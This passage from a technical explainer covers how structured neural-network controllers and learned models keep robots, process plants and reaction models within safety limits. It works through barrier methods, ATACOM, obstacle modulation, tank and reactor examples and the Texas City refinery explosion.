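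For the wheeled robot, the region could be the last 20 centimetres before the line. If the policy and the plant are both affine there, the robot's velocity at any point in the region lies between the velocities at its two ends. If both ends pass the test, so does every point in between. With more state variables, the region has more corners, but checking the corners is still enough.

At 10 centimetres, the robot may use any command from 0 to 1, but it may not approach the line. It can't enter the buffer from outside, so it has to work at least 20 centimetres from the line, whereas the plain factor lets it get arbitrarily close. The network also loses freedom within the buffer, because an affine policy can't apply a separate rule to one part of it. The guarantee begins only when training has produced a network that passes the test at the corners, while the product form's proof, where it applies,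 holds from the first random weights.

Bouvier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and a seven-jointed robot arm. On the arm, they report better constraint satisfaction and higher reward than all the methods they compared it with.

Their extension to constraints of higher relative degree lets the state enter the buffer and then slows it down. For a mass at distance x from a wall, the permitted speed in the buffer is βx, where β is a constant, and the braking must be at least β times the current speed, plus a margin of 2ε. Here ε bounds the difference between the plant's real acceleration and an affine approximation. The margin is 2ε because this error can enter twice, first between the measured acceleration at a corner and the approximation, and again between the approximation and the real acceleration at a point inside.

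Bouvier and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole that had to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical on one side. The buffer began at 0.1 radians, where the pole could be falling at up to 1 radian per second, so β was 10. They measured ε as 0.53. A pole entering at the top speed therefore had to slow down at a rate of at least 11.06 radians per second squared. The buffer had 12 corners because the cart's position and speed also had limits.

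With the new method, none of the plotted trajectories that entered the buffer crossed the limit, while some from an ordinary network did. In the paper's simulated space shuttle landing, the shuttle hit the ground too fast under the ordinary network but landed softly under the new method. The usual barrier methods don't apply directly to the shuttle because its control input, its angle to the airflow, enters the equations nonlinearly.

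Measuring ε still requires some knowledge of the plant. Samples show how nonlinear the plant is at the sampled states, but it may be more nonlinear somewhere between them. The proof needs an upper bound, so the designer has to add an allowance that the samples alone can't justify.

### Learning the barrier condition too

The barrier condition contains a constant α that the designer usually sets by hand. With α = 2, the robot at 10 centimetres may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and with α = 8 it may approach at up to 0.8. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a second network to choose α at each state. On the boundary h is zero, so αh is zero whatever α the second network chooses, and the condition still forbids any outward motion.

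Their controller, CAffNet-Lite, enforces the condition without solving a quadratic program. If the raw command violates a limit, the controller calculates candidate commands that lie either on a single limit or where as many limits meet as there are inputs. It discards those that violate any other limit and uses the remaining one nearest the raw command. Unlike HardNet, it accepts more limits than inputs. The number of candidates can still be large, reaching 4,865 with 20 limits and four inputs. The earlier version, which also tried points where two or three limits meet, had 6,195.

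A command chosen in this way can jump when two candidates are equally near, so the usual argument from unique trajectories doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues prove that every possible trajectory stays in the safe set, including those that follow a mixture of the commands on either side of a jump. They assume a valid barrier function and a non-empty set of safe commands at every state. The second assumption can fail because the simplest version doesn't limit the second network's output, α. If α were −20 at 10 centimetres, the robot would have to retreat at 2 metres per second, twice its top speed. At ten commands a second, α also needs an upper limit of 10, the same as the raw output did.

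In tests on a simulated robot that follows velocity commands, with five random seeds, both versions of CAffNet had the lowest average cost and no constraint violations. HardNet and an ordinary network, both trained with a penalty, had some violations. A quadratic program with fixed α had a higher cost and took longer to run.

### Learning the backup controller

For a plant with momentum, finding a valid safe set is the harder problem. The backup method described earlier finds one during operation by simulating a backup controller from the current state. A better backup controller gives a larger safe set, because the simulated path can start from more states and still safely reach the small set that the designer has already proved safe.

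*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that trains the backup controller. In the first phase, a network learns to reach the small set as quickly as possible without breaking the constraint. In the second, another network learns the task through a projection layer that allows only commands after which the backup can still succeed.

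Only the small set and its simple linear controller need a separate proof. If the backup network has learned badly, fewer states pass the simulated check and the robot becomes more cautious, but the check remains valid. The backup's command always passes, so every state in the larger set has a safe command within the motor's limits. The proof assumes that the plant's equations are known and free of random disturbances, that the robot starts inside the larger set, and that the computer checks the simulated path at close enough intervals.

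Yun and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a vehicle keeping to a lane and a quadrotor with ten state variables flying a vertical loop. They report 100% safety and better performance than every method they compared it with. They also prove that the second phase can in principle find the best policy that the learned backup permits. That policy may be worse than the best safe policy if the backup has missed some states from which recovery was possible.

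### Learning within a family of gains

In the product xN, the raw output acts as a gain, the number by which a feedback controller multiplies a measured quantity. A designer can extend this idea to plants with momentum by having the network set gains within a range where a proof holds.

For the mass and the oval safe set h = 1 − x² − 2v², the designer can add a damper to the spring-like fallback used earlier. The force becomes u = −x/2 − cv, where the network sets the damper's strength c at each state. Then h' = 4cv², which is non-negative whenever c is. The oval is therefore forward invariant for any network that outputs a bounded, non-negative c. For a given c, the damper brakes harder the faster the mass moves.

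Switching between gains can be unsafe even when each would be safe if it stayed fixed. Suppose the network chooses the stiffness k in u = −kx, with no damper. A mass released at rest 1 metre from the middle stays within 1 metre for any fixed positive k. But if the network uses k = 1 on the way in and k = 1/4 on the way out, the mass passes the middle at 1 metre per second and swings out to 2 metres on the other side. So the proof has to use one safe set for all the gains together. This requirement restricts the network more than a gauge map does, but the computer only has to evaluate the network and a short formula.

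The table gives the commands available to the wheeled robot under the main structures, with the motor's limit of 1 metre per second.

| Structure | At 10 cm | On the line | What the proof needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor xN, with N within ±2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | The drift does not point outwards on the line |
| Gauge map or projection, α = 2 | −0.2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | The drift and the input's effect |
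| Learned α, between 0 and 8 | −0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | The drift and the input's effect |
| Affine buffer, 20 cm wide | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Measured motion and a bound on nonlinearity |

### When no safe command exists

Suppose the robot is on a belt that moves towards the line at 1.5 metres per second. At 10 centimetres from the line, the barrier condition requires a command of at least 1.3, which the motor can't deliver. No structure can satisfy the condition, but different structures fail in different ways.

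When no command satisfies all the constraints, a quadratic program has no solution, so the solver reports an error and the motor command depends on how the programmer handled that case. A gauge map has no centre to start from, and CAffNet-Lite has no candidate that passes. HardNet's formula still returns a number, 1.3 for a raw output of 0.5 and 1 for a raw output of 2, but gives no warning. The plain factor gives no warning either, and its command pushes back least because it can't exceed 0.2 at this distance.

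An affine buffer would reveal the problem before deployment, because the network would fail at the corners however it was trained. PS2-RL rules out the problem for states within its set, but not for a robot that starts outside it.

A published barrier function can also have this defect. Yang and colleagues assume that theirs is valid. On the car task, it requires the distance in metres to be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. With the coefficients they give, no permitted command can keep a car that is at this limit and travelling faster than 25 metres per second from breaking the rule. For example, a car at 30 metres per second is at the limit when it is 54 metres from the car ahead. Even under full braking, it comes up to 1.9 metres closer than the rule allows before the gap recovers. It doesn't crash, and the tests they report stayed safe.

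### When the model is wrong

If the belt moves at only 0.1 metres per second but the designer doesn't know about it, the gauge map and the projection layer both allow a command of 0 on the line, so the belt can carry the robot across. If the layer keeps working beyond the line, the barrier condition again keeps the robot within 5 centimetres of the line, whereas the clipped plain factor sets no such limit. A network behind a gauge map or a projection layer can also learn to resist the belt if it trains on the real robot, because the commands needed to do so remain available. An affine buffer accounts for the belt automatically because the measured motion includes it, but only at the belt's speed during the measurements.

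Without drift, the plain factor still works if the motor is wired backwards. With the same fault, the gauge map and the projection layer would allow a command of 1, which drives a robot 10 centimetres from the line over it in a tenth of a second. Once the robot is over the line, they would allow only commands that take it further out.

An error in the assumed mass changes the safe set for the family of gains. Suppose the mass is assumed to be 1 kilogram but is actually 2, and the network has set the damper to zero. If the mass starts in the middle at the highest speed the oval allows, it swings out to 1.41 metres instead of 1.

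On real machines, errors in the model, the sensors and the timing of commands occur together. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a quadratic-program filter that limits joint positions, speeds and torques and prevents collisions. On an H1 humanoid robot, a policy already trained for safety violated the constraints 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it, a reduction of 92%. Any of these errors could have caused the remaining violations, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which did.

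## What have robots with vanishing motion commands shown?

Many robots have to steer around obstacles, but multiplying the whole velocity by a single factor slows sideways motion by the same proportion as the approach, as it did for the robot patrolling along a wall. Suppose a robot follows velocity commands and must not touch a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre. When it is 12 centimetres from the surface, the command is 0.6 metres per second towards the pillar and 0.8 sideways. A factor of 0.2 reduces these speeds to 0.12 and 0.16, but only the reduction towards the pillar makes the robot safer.

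With several obstacles, the designer has to multiply the factors so that the command is zero at every surface. Suppose four such pillars stand at the corners of a square, each with its centre 2 metres from the robot, and each factor is 1 − 1/d², where d is the distance in metres from that pillar's centre. In the middle, the robot is a metre from every surface, but the product of the four factors is only 0.32. Halfway through the gap between two pillars, the product is 0.20, even though the robot is moving parallel to both surfaces. Each additional pillar slows the robot further, even if it is on the far side of the room.

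The main robot experiments with vanishing commands therefore use close relatives of the scalar form, which scale each direction of motion separately.

### Scaling each direction separately

In *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces*, Huber, Slotine and Billard (2021) use a modulation matrix, which splits the velocity into parts and multiplies each by its own factor. For each obstacle, they define a distance function Γ that equals 1 at the surface and grows outwards. For a round pillar, the simplest Γ is the square of the ratio of the distance from the centre to the radius. One part of the velocity lies along the line between the robot and a reference point inside the obstacle, and the matrix multiplies it by 1 − 1/Γ. It multiplies the remaining parts, which run parallel to the surface, by 1 + 1/Γ.

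At 12 centimetres from the pillar, Γ = 1.25, so the factors are 0.2 and 1.8. The robot still approaches at only 0.12 metres per second, but its sideways speed rises from 0.8 to 1.44. The increase imitates an incompressible fluid, which has to speed up where an obstacle narrows its path.

The robot can't reach the pillar, for the same reason that the wheeled robot couldn't reach its line. Let s be the gap to the surface in metres. For this pillar, 1 − 1/Γ is never more than 2s. If the network never commands an approach faster than V, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most 2Vs, so

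s(t) ≥ s(0) exp(−2Vt).

For other shapes, the line from the reference point may meet the surface at a slant. The argument still works because, at the surface, the matrix removes the part of the velocity along that line and leaves only motion parallel to the surface. Huber and colleagues prove this for star-shaped obstacles, which have an interior point from which the whole surface is visible, and for star-shaped rooms with the robot inside. The proof treats the robot as a point that follows its velocity command exactly.

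They also describe two variants. One imitates friction by reducing the robot's speed to 1 − 1/Γ of the original while keeping the modulated direction. This brings back the slow sideways motion to make the robot more cautious near people. The other adds repulsion by replacing 1 − 1/Γ with 1 − c/Γ, where c is greater than 1, whenever the original command points towards the obstacle. With c = 2, the factor is negative for Γ below 2, so the robot backs away. A command that points away passes at full strength, as in one-sided scaling. The table gives the velocity at Γ = 1.25, before any limit on the robot's speed.

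| Structure | Towards the pillar | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| No factor | 0.60 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Scalar factor | 0.12 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Modulation matrix | 0.12 m/s | 1.44 m/s |
| Modulation with friction | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Modulation with repulsion, c = 2 | −0.36 m/s | 1.44 m/s |

Repulsion works by reversing the network's own command, so if the network outputs zero, the robot doesn't push back against drift.

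Modulation can also leave a robot safe but stuck. If the command points straight at the pillar, its sideways part is zero, and multiplying that by 1.8 leaves it at zero. A robot heading straight for a target behind the pillar gets stuck on only one line of approach. Learned motions often curve, and *From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning Using Local Rotation of Dynamical Systems* (Huber, 2022) shows that modulation can then create local minima on the obstacle's surface, where trajectories from a whole region end. Huber proposes turning the velocity towards a direction along the surface without changing the speed. The method is at an early stage, and he leaves the general proofs of convergence to later work.

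### Several obstacles, some of them moving

When there are several obstacles, Huber and colleagues modulate the velocity separately for each one and take a weighted mean of the results. The mean averages the directions as angles, so opposite velocities don't cancel out. An obstacle's weight approaches 1 as the robot nears its surface. Between the two pillars, both now speed the robot up instead of slowing it to a fifth of its speed.

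When an obstacle moves at velocity w, the method applies the matrix M to the robot's velocity relative to the obstacle and then adds w back:

u = M(N − w) + w,

where N is the velocity that the policy asks for. At the surface, the robot therefore retreats exactly as fast as the obstacle advances. A robot waiting at its target may have to leave it, because w remains in the formula even when N is zero.

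The method needs an estimate of w. If the pillar approaches faster than estimated, the error has the same effect as the conveyor belt, and there is again a zone near the surface where no bounded command can prevent contact.

The robot must also be able to outrun the obstacle, and keeping within its speed limit must not make its retreat too slow. Suppose it can move at 1 metre per second, the pillar approaches at 0.7, and the modulated command is 0.9 away from the pillar and 1.2 sideways. Scaling the whole command down to the limit gives 0.6 away and 0.8 sideways, so the robot retreats more slowly than the pillar approaches. Huber and colleagues instead set the retreat to 0.7, matching the pillar's speed, and cut the sideways speed to 0.71.

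In their simulations, a robot had to pass two ellipses that moved and changed shape at random, always more slowly than the robot's top speed. In 300 trials, it reached the target in 77% and collided in 23%. A classical potential field, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, collided in only 1% but got stuck in 60%. The theorem rules out contact under these conditions, so the collisions must come from something it leaves out. Likely causes are the simulation's time steps and cases where both ellipses close in together. The proof relies on a single obstacle's weight approaching 1, which can't happen for two obstacles at once.

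In the real-world test, a simple hand-written rule steered QOLO, a powered wheelchair, towards a target across a market square in Lausanne on a Saturday morning. A driver on board could stop it. The chair reached its goal in all five runs without intervention, though the average crowd density was between 150 and 260 people per 1,000 square metres. Because a wheelchair can't move sideways, the method controlled a point 0.53 metres in front of the wheel axle and turned that point's sideways velocity into rotation. If the point has to move sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the chair turns at nearly 1 radian per second, and the driver reported high angular acceleration. The runs show that the method can work in a crowd, but five are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

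### Learned motion on real arms

The modulation matrix can be applied to a velocity from any source, including a neural network. Coulombe and Lin (2022), in *Generating Stable and Collision-Free Policies through Lyapunov Function Learning*, trained a network on demonstrations to represent a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path to the target. The policy moves the robot in the direction that reduces this quantity fastest, and the modulation matrix then changes the velocity near obstacles.

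Coulombe and Lin wrap each part of the robot and each obstacle in a convex shape, whereas earlier versions of the matrix treated the robot as a point. They set Γ = D/(D − g), where D is the distance between reference points in the two shapes and g is the gap between their surfaces. With D = 50 centimetres and g = 10 centimetres, Γ is again 1.25, so the part of the motion that closes the gap shrinks to a fifth of its original size.

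After training on 1,209 computed demonstrations, the robot had to carry an object from the top of a shelf to a place beneath it. In simulation, an older learning method hit the shelf without modulation and avoided it with modulation, which is good evidence for the matrix. Coulombe and Lin's own policy avoided the shelf either way. The real arm, a Meca500, then performed the task from several starting positions without touching the shelf. Because this policy had avoided the shelf in simulation even without modulation, the hardware test is weak evidence of what the matrix contributed.

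In *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024) build a different guarantee into the network. It is contractive for all weights, so trajectories from different starting points always draw closer together. With the modulation matrix added afterwards, a seven-jointed Franka arm moved its hand around a cylinder that blocked the demonstrated path. The matrix protected only the hand. Protecting the elbow and other links would require a matrix that accounts for the robot's whole body and a network trained on joint movements. Huber and colleagues describe a way to cover the links by checking several points along each one, and tested it on simulated arms moving in a plane.

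### ATACOM

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) handle many constraints and a known drift in one formula. Their method is called ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold. They write each constraint as k ≤ 0, so k corresponds to −h, and add a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the room left. This turns the inequality into the equation k + μ = 0. The states and slacks that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. At each point, the network's output determines a motion within the tangent space, which is the set of directions that run along the surface.

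Moving along the surface is safe only if the slack never becomes negative. The method therefore gives the slack its own equation of motion,

μ' = α(μ)u_μ,

where u_μ is a bounded artificial input and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The slack's rate of change is thus exactly zero when the slack is zero. Since α is also Lipschitz, the proof for the wheeled robot applies with μ in place of x, and a positive slack never reaches zero in finite time. Liu and colleagues word their lemma as if one positive lower bound held for all time. Their proof gives a bound that shrinks as time passes, so the slack can still approach zero.

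For the wheeled robot and its line, ATACOM reduces to the product form. Here k = −x, so the slack is x itself. With α(μ) = βμ, the method gives

u = βx/√(1 + β²x²) · N.

The factor is zero on the line and approaches 1 far from it. With β = 10, it is 0.10 at 1 centimetre, 0.71 at 10 centimetres and almost 1 at 1 metre. If the robot can also move along the line, the factor leaves that motion unchanged because it is in a separate tangent direction.

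In the published algorithm, unlike in the theory, the factor at the boundary is slightly above zero. At each reading, the computer sets the slack to the measured room left, but never below a small tolerance.

ATACOM adds two more terms to the command. The first cancels the known drift. A refinement applies this term only when the drift points towards the boundary, because otherwise a robot that has just avoided a moving obstacle follows it as it leaves. The second term brings the state back if it has crossed the boundary, at a rate set by a constant λ. For the wheeled robot with λ = 2, this is the push of 2·max(−x, 0) that returned the robot to its line in the earlier comparison. This term can fail deep inside a forbidden region. At the exact centre of a symmetrical obstacle, for instance, the constraint has no slope, so the formula gives no direction out.

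ATACOM gives each constraint its own slack, so a nearby wall doesn't slow motion along it. Suppose a robot is 1 centimetre from one wall and 1 metre from a perpendicular wall. With β = 10, ATACOM multiplies motion towards or away from the near wall by 0.10 and motion along it by nearly 1. Scaling both motions by the product of the two distances in metres would multiply them by 0.01.

ATACOM can handle more constraints than inputs, which the closed formula in HardNet doesn't allow. It requires only that the number of constraints at their limits at any moment not exceed the number of inputs, and that the inputs can affect each of those constraints independently. For a plant with momentum, the constraint must also include speed, which Liu and colleagues add in much the same way as the earlier limit on approach speed.

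They tested different slack functions by training a simulated robot, controlled by its velocity, to reach a target past a round obstacle. In 25 training runs per setting, at 100 commands a second, the robot never hit the obstacle. But with a linear slack function and β = 0.3, it couldn't reach the target in the time allowed. For a single wall, that choice gives a factor of only 0.29 even 1 metre away. The robot learned better with steeper functions, but these need more frequent commands.

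### A limit on the violation

No controller can cancel a disturbance it doesn't know about, but ATACOM limits how far the disturbance can push the state past the boundary. Let c be the size of the violation. The return term reduces it at a rate of λc. If the disturbance never exceeds ω in size, and the slope of k never exceeds J, the disturbance increases c at a rate of at most Jω. So

c' ≤ −λc + Jω,

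and a state that starts inside can never violate the constraint by more than Jω/λ. For the wheeled robot on its belt, λ = 2 gives the same 5 centimetres as the barrier condition with α = 2, and λ = 10 gives 1 centimetre.

This bound holds for any bounded network, so training can't push the violation past it. Liu and colleagues extend their safety argument to the random actions of reinforcement learning by treating each new action as a switch to a different controller, with a minimum time between switches. A designer who knows ω can recover a hard constraint by moving the boundary inwards by Jω/λ. A higher λ shrinks this margin but demands more of the motor. The interval between commands limits both λ and the raw output.

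In a simulation of a small quadrotor following a figure of eight between walls, ATACOM kept a larger share of training episodes safe than a quadratic-program filter did, with and without disturbances. The disturbances were Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so the bound above doesn't cover the test with them.

Moving obstacles are a disturbance that the robot can partly measure. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes in each of several settings, with a hand-written policy that headed for a target. They gave the controller the obstacles' exact velocities, velocities estimated from noisy positions, or no velocities. For ten obstacles moving in circles, the table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its target without a collision.

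| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | No velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even with exact velocities, the robot collided when an obstacle was too fast to escape, or when several closed in and no available command avoided them all. Each constraint was reasonable, but together they didn't describe a set in which the robot could stay. A faster or more accurate controller can't fix that, and the researchers suggest using reachability analysis to design the constraints instead.

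### Air hockey

The most demanding test of ATACOM was air hockey. A KUKA arm with seven joints had to strike a puck into the opponent's goal without hitting the table. In simulation, 21 constraints limited the joint positions, the heights of the hand, elbow and shoulder, and the hand's distance from three edges of the table.

The researchers first gave the controller a wrong value for the arm's top speed. When the assumed speed was too low, the arm hit the puck more slowly and generally broke fewer constraints. When the assumed speed was too high, the controller produced commands that the arm couldn't follow, and violations increased. With the correct value, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because it received only 50 commands a second and didn't follow them exactly.

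Capping joint speeds when a command is too fast can change the direction of the motion as well as its speed. Suppose the hand has to slide along the table's edge. One joint contributes 0.6 metres per second away from the edge and another contributes 0.6 towards it, so the two cancel. If the first joint is capped at 0.5, the hand moves towards the edge at 0.1 metres per second, although the command was parallel to it.

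The policy scored with 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real arm, because the arm and the puck moved differently than in simulation. Liu and colleagues then trained it for another 3,000 episodes on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, and its success rate rose to 71%. An earlier planning-based method, which hit the puck harder, had a success rate of 30%.

After the first 500 episodes, the policy performed worse than it had at the start, but the largest constraint violation stayed close to zero in every evaluation. This is the best evidence here that the structure can enforce constraints even when the policy performs badly. The violations were measured only in the evaluations, which consisted of 100 shots after every 500 training episodes. They don't cover the 3,000 training episodes, in which the policy also tried random variations.

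### Commands that the robot does not carry out

In most of these systems, the formula's output goes to a lower-level controller rather than straight to the motors. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (Pérez-Dattari and Kober, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned model generates the motion and the lower-level controller makes the robot track it. Coulombe and Lin's policy supplied a series of positions for a standard arm controller to reach. The proofs apply to the commanded motion, so the robot is safe only if the lower-level controller tracks that motion closely enough, just as the wheeled robot's guarantee needed a fast enough motor.

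Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues used an impedance controller, which makes the hand behave as if a spring connected it to its commanded position. The hand gives way when someone pushes it, which is useful around people, but it also gives way under a load the controller doesn't compensate for. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, such a payload of 1 kilogram pulls the hand down by 2 centimetres. A vanishing velocity command can't prevent this, because it limits only how the commanded position moves.

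Limiting velocity doesn't limit force either. If a table is 1 centimetre higher than the model assumes, the hand touches it while the commanded position is still moving down. When that position stops at the modelled surface, the spring presses the hand onto the table with 5 newtons. A position controller that is a hundred times stiffer would press with 500 newtons. In both cases the force remains even though the commanded velocity is zero, as the formula requires.

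### Obstacles with the wrong shape, or none

Scaling each direction separately depends on the controller's model of the surface's orientation. At the surface, the modulation matrix doubles the speed along it, so a command of 0.8 metres per second becomes 1.6. If the modelled wall is tilted by 5 degrees from the real one, up to 0.14 metres per second of that motion goes into the wall. The scalar factor is less sensitive to this error because it would hold the robot still at the same point, though this freezing also makes it inconvenient.

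Even with a perfect model, a robot can cross a curved wall if it moves in a straight line between commands. Suppose it touches the inside wall of a round room with a radius of 2 metres and moves along the wall at 1.6 metres per second. If it holds that command for a tenth of a second, it ends up 6 millimetres beyond the wall. On the outside of a pillar, the same straight line would lead away from the surface.

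An object in the robot's grip changes the robot's shape. If the object sticks out 5 centimetres further than the model assumes, and the reference points are 50 centimetres apart, Γ is still 1.11 when the object touches the shelf, so a tenth of the approach speed remains. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second, the object hits the shelf at 5 centimetres per second.

A robot whose speed falls to zero at every wall can't leave a room, so Huber and colleagues use a map to locate doorways and switch the modulation off in front of them. If someone has closed a door since the map was made, the robot has no protection there unless it detects the door as a separate obstacle. Learned geometry can also be wrong. In earlier ATACOM experiments, a mobile robot reached into a shelf using a network's estimate of the distance to nearby surfaces, so any error in the estimate moved the enforced boundary.

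If the sensors miss an obstacle, the command has no factor for it, and if they detect it late, the factor is in the wrong place. The wheelchair in Lausanne computed its commands 50 to 100 times a second, but its tracker located people only about five times a second. Between tracker updates, someone walking at 1 metre per second moves about 20 centimetres, which is a large part of the 50-centimetre margin that also had to allow for the chair's size. A second experimenter watched the tracker's output during the runs in case the tracker stopped working.

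## What goes wrong in process plants outside the modelled range?

Some quantities in a process plant, such as concentrations and liquid levels, cannot fall below zero. A reaction that consumes a substance slows as the substance runs out and stops when none is left. A tank with a drain in its floor stops losing water when it is empty. In both cases the rate of loss falls to zero at the boundary, as it does in the product form, but because of the plant's physics rather than a factor built into the controller.

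According to *Neural CRNs* (2024), which describes neural networks made of chemical reactions, every negative term in a substance's rate of change must contain that substance's own concentration. If x and y are concentrations, x' = 3 − 2x satisfies this rule. The equation x' = 3 − 2y breaks it, because at x = 0 and y = 2 the rate is −1, which takes x below zero. When the rule holds, the region without negative values is forward invariant, meaning that concentrations that start there stay there. *Spatially-Coupled Network RNA Velocities* (2026) defines a non-negative system by this property.

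### Learned models that stay above zero

Researchers build the same factor into learned models of reactions. *Integral chemical reaction neural networks* (2026) describes a type of network in which each reaction rate is a constant times a product of concentrations, each raised to a learned power. A reaction that consumes x at the rate kxy stops at x = 0 for any k. But if the learned power of x were zero, the rate would not depend on x, and the modelled reaction would continue after x ran out.

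Alsammani and Martcheva (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics*, prove a similar result for epidemics. Their model moves people between groups, such as the susceptible and the infected. Each outflow is the size of the group times a non-negative learned rate per person, so no group's size can become negative, whatever the weights. They also show that if a modeller instead adds a network's output to the equations, an empty group's size falls below zero immediately whenever its total rate of change is negative.

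A non-negative learned consumption rate does not keep x from falling below zero unless it is multiplied by x. *Learning dynamical systems with biochemically informed neural ordinary differential equations* (Fonseca, Laubenbacher and Böttcher, 2026) represents each process by a small network and, where necessary, gives it a final unit that cannot output a negative number. This fixes the direction of the process, but consumption at any positive rate when x = 0 still takes x below zero. One such unit, softplus, is always positive, so a modeller would have to multiply its output by x to make consumption stop at x = 0.

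The factor has a drawback here too. Philipps, Körner and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Negative Universal Differential Equations With Applications in Systems Biology*, found that it can bias training, though choosing the factor carefully reduces the bias. *Developing hybrid mechanistic and data-driven personalized prediction models for platelet dynamics* (2025) applies their method to patients' platelet counts.

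A model that never predicts a negative concentration can still be badly wrong outside the range of its training data. Alsammani and Martcheva prove that two learned models can agree at every state an observed epidemic passed through and still disagree about whether a new outbreak would spread. That prediction depends on the learned rates when almost nobody is infected, a state the data may not cover. Their bound on the error grows with the distance between that state and the data. A reaction model trained on data from 40 to 80 °C has the same weakness at 120 °C.

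### A tank with one learned valve

Nothing in the water makes the inflow stop at the top of a tank, so there the controller has to supply the factor. Consider a tank with a floor area of 2 m², a brim at 3 m and no outflow. Let L be the level in metres. The learned valve admits

q = (1 − L/3)N

cubic metres per second, where the raw output N is never negative. Dividing by the area gives L' = (1 − L/3)N/2. As with the wheeled robot and its line, the level never reaches the brim as long as N is bounded.

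Suppose another pipe, which the designer did not model, adds 0.01 m³ each second. The learned valve shuts at the brim, but the other pipe would still raise the level by 5 millimetres each second, so 10 litres a second run over the edge.

The same drift carried the robot over its line, but the robot could drive away while it was still far enough from the line. The valve can only add water, so even if the network keeps it shut from the start, the other pipe fills the empty tank in ten minutes. A factor that scales the flow through one valve cannot limit the flow through another pipe.

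A margin only gives the operator time to respond. If an operator needs two minutes to find and close the other pipe, the level rises 60 centimetres in that time, so the factor would have to reach zero at 2.4 metres. A lasting repair needs a way to remove water, such as a drain that the fallback command opens. An overflow pipe is simpler because it needs no sensor or command, but it must be wide enough for all the inflows together.

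### Valves and delays

The learned valve can be the source of the unmodelled flow. If the valve passes 50 litres a second when fully open and jams at a fifth of that flow, it admits the same 10 litres a second as the forgotten pipe. A smaller fault also raises the level, but more slowly. A closed valve that leaks half a litre a second raises it by 30 centimetres in 20 minutes.

Delay can make the tank overflow even when every valve works. Suppose the valve stands at the head of a channel, and water takes a minute to reach the tank. The level is steady at 2 metres when the network starts to output N = 0.06. For the first minute after water arrives, the tank fills at the rate set for a level of 2 metres. The level reaches the brim 115 seconds after the water first arrives. The valve then shuts, but about 230 litres are still in the channel. Capping N at 0.036 would prevent this overflow, so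 the designer needs to know the delay before choosing the cap.

### Heat that continues after the feed stops

In a chemical reactor, the limit is often on temperature, while the controller sets the feed. The obvious multiplicative factor shuts the feed valve at the maximum temperature, but the material already in the reactor keeps reacting and releasing heat.

Suppose the reactor holds 1,000 kilograms of liquid, which needs 2,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree. Each kilogram of feed releases 1,000 kilojoules as it reacts, enough to warm the liquid by half a degree. If the cooling fails at 90 °C with 50 kilograms of feed still unreacted, the temperature will climb past the 100 °C limit to 115 °C, even if the feed stops at once.

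The repair resembles the one for the sliding mass, where the safe set had to include the stopping distance. Let T be the temperature and m the unreacted feed in kilograms, and define

h = 100 − T − 0.5m.

This is the temperature margin that would remain after everything in the reactor had reacted. The reaction raises T and lowers m in proportion, so its effects cancel in h', leaving −0.5 times the feed rate. With a feed rate of hN, the original proof applies again, and cooling only increases h. With 50 kilograms unreacted, the feed now has to stop at 75 °C.

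The controller has to estimate m from the feed and a model of the reaction, because a thermometer doesn't measure it. The formula also assumes only one reaction. If a second one starts at 95 °C and releases its own heat, h no longer predicts the peak temperature. A designer who tested the reactor only up to 90 °C would have no data showing this.

### Responses that change sign

Some plants respond to an input in one direction over part of their range and in the opposite direction over the rest. Microbes that feed on a substance may grow faster as its concentration rises, until it starts to poison them. The Haldane rate law describes this. With suitable constants, the growth rate per hour at a concentration of S grams per litre is

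S/(1 + S + S²/4).

The growth rate peaks at 0.5 when S = 2. If it must stay above 0.4, S has to stay between about 0.76 and 5.24. A factor that vanishes at both limits shuts off the feed there, but the microbes keep consuming substrate, so S falls. This is safe at the upper limit, where growth recovers as S falls, but at the lower limit it takes the growth rate below 0.4.

A safeguard that relies on the direction of the response can do worse. If its designer had data only from below 2 grams per litre, its model would predict that more food always speeds up growth. If a feeding error then pushed S well above 2, the safeguard would respond to falling growth by adding food, which would slow growth further. Fonseca and colleagues found that small networks could reproduce a Haldane curve from 1,000 samples. However, samples from only the rising half of the curve would contain no evidence that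 growth falls at higher concentrations.

### Texas City

In all these examples the controller at least received a correct measurement. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. No learned controller was involved. According to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a distillation tower overfilled during a restart, and a blowdown drum released hot hydrocarbons. When the liquid in the tower reached 30 metres, fifteen times its normal level, the level transmitter showed 2.64 metres and falling.

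*The gauge was pointed at the floor*, an article in the newsletter Before Human Error, explains why the instrument could not have shown the true level. The instrument covered only the bottom 9 feet (about 2.7 metres) of a 170-foot (about 52-metre) tower. Above that range, more liquid could not raise the reading.

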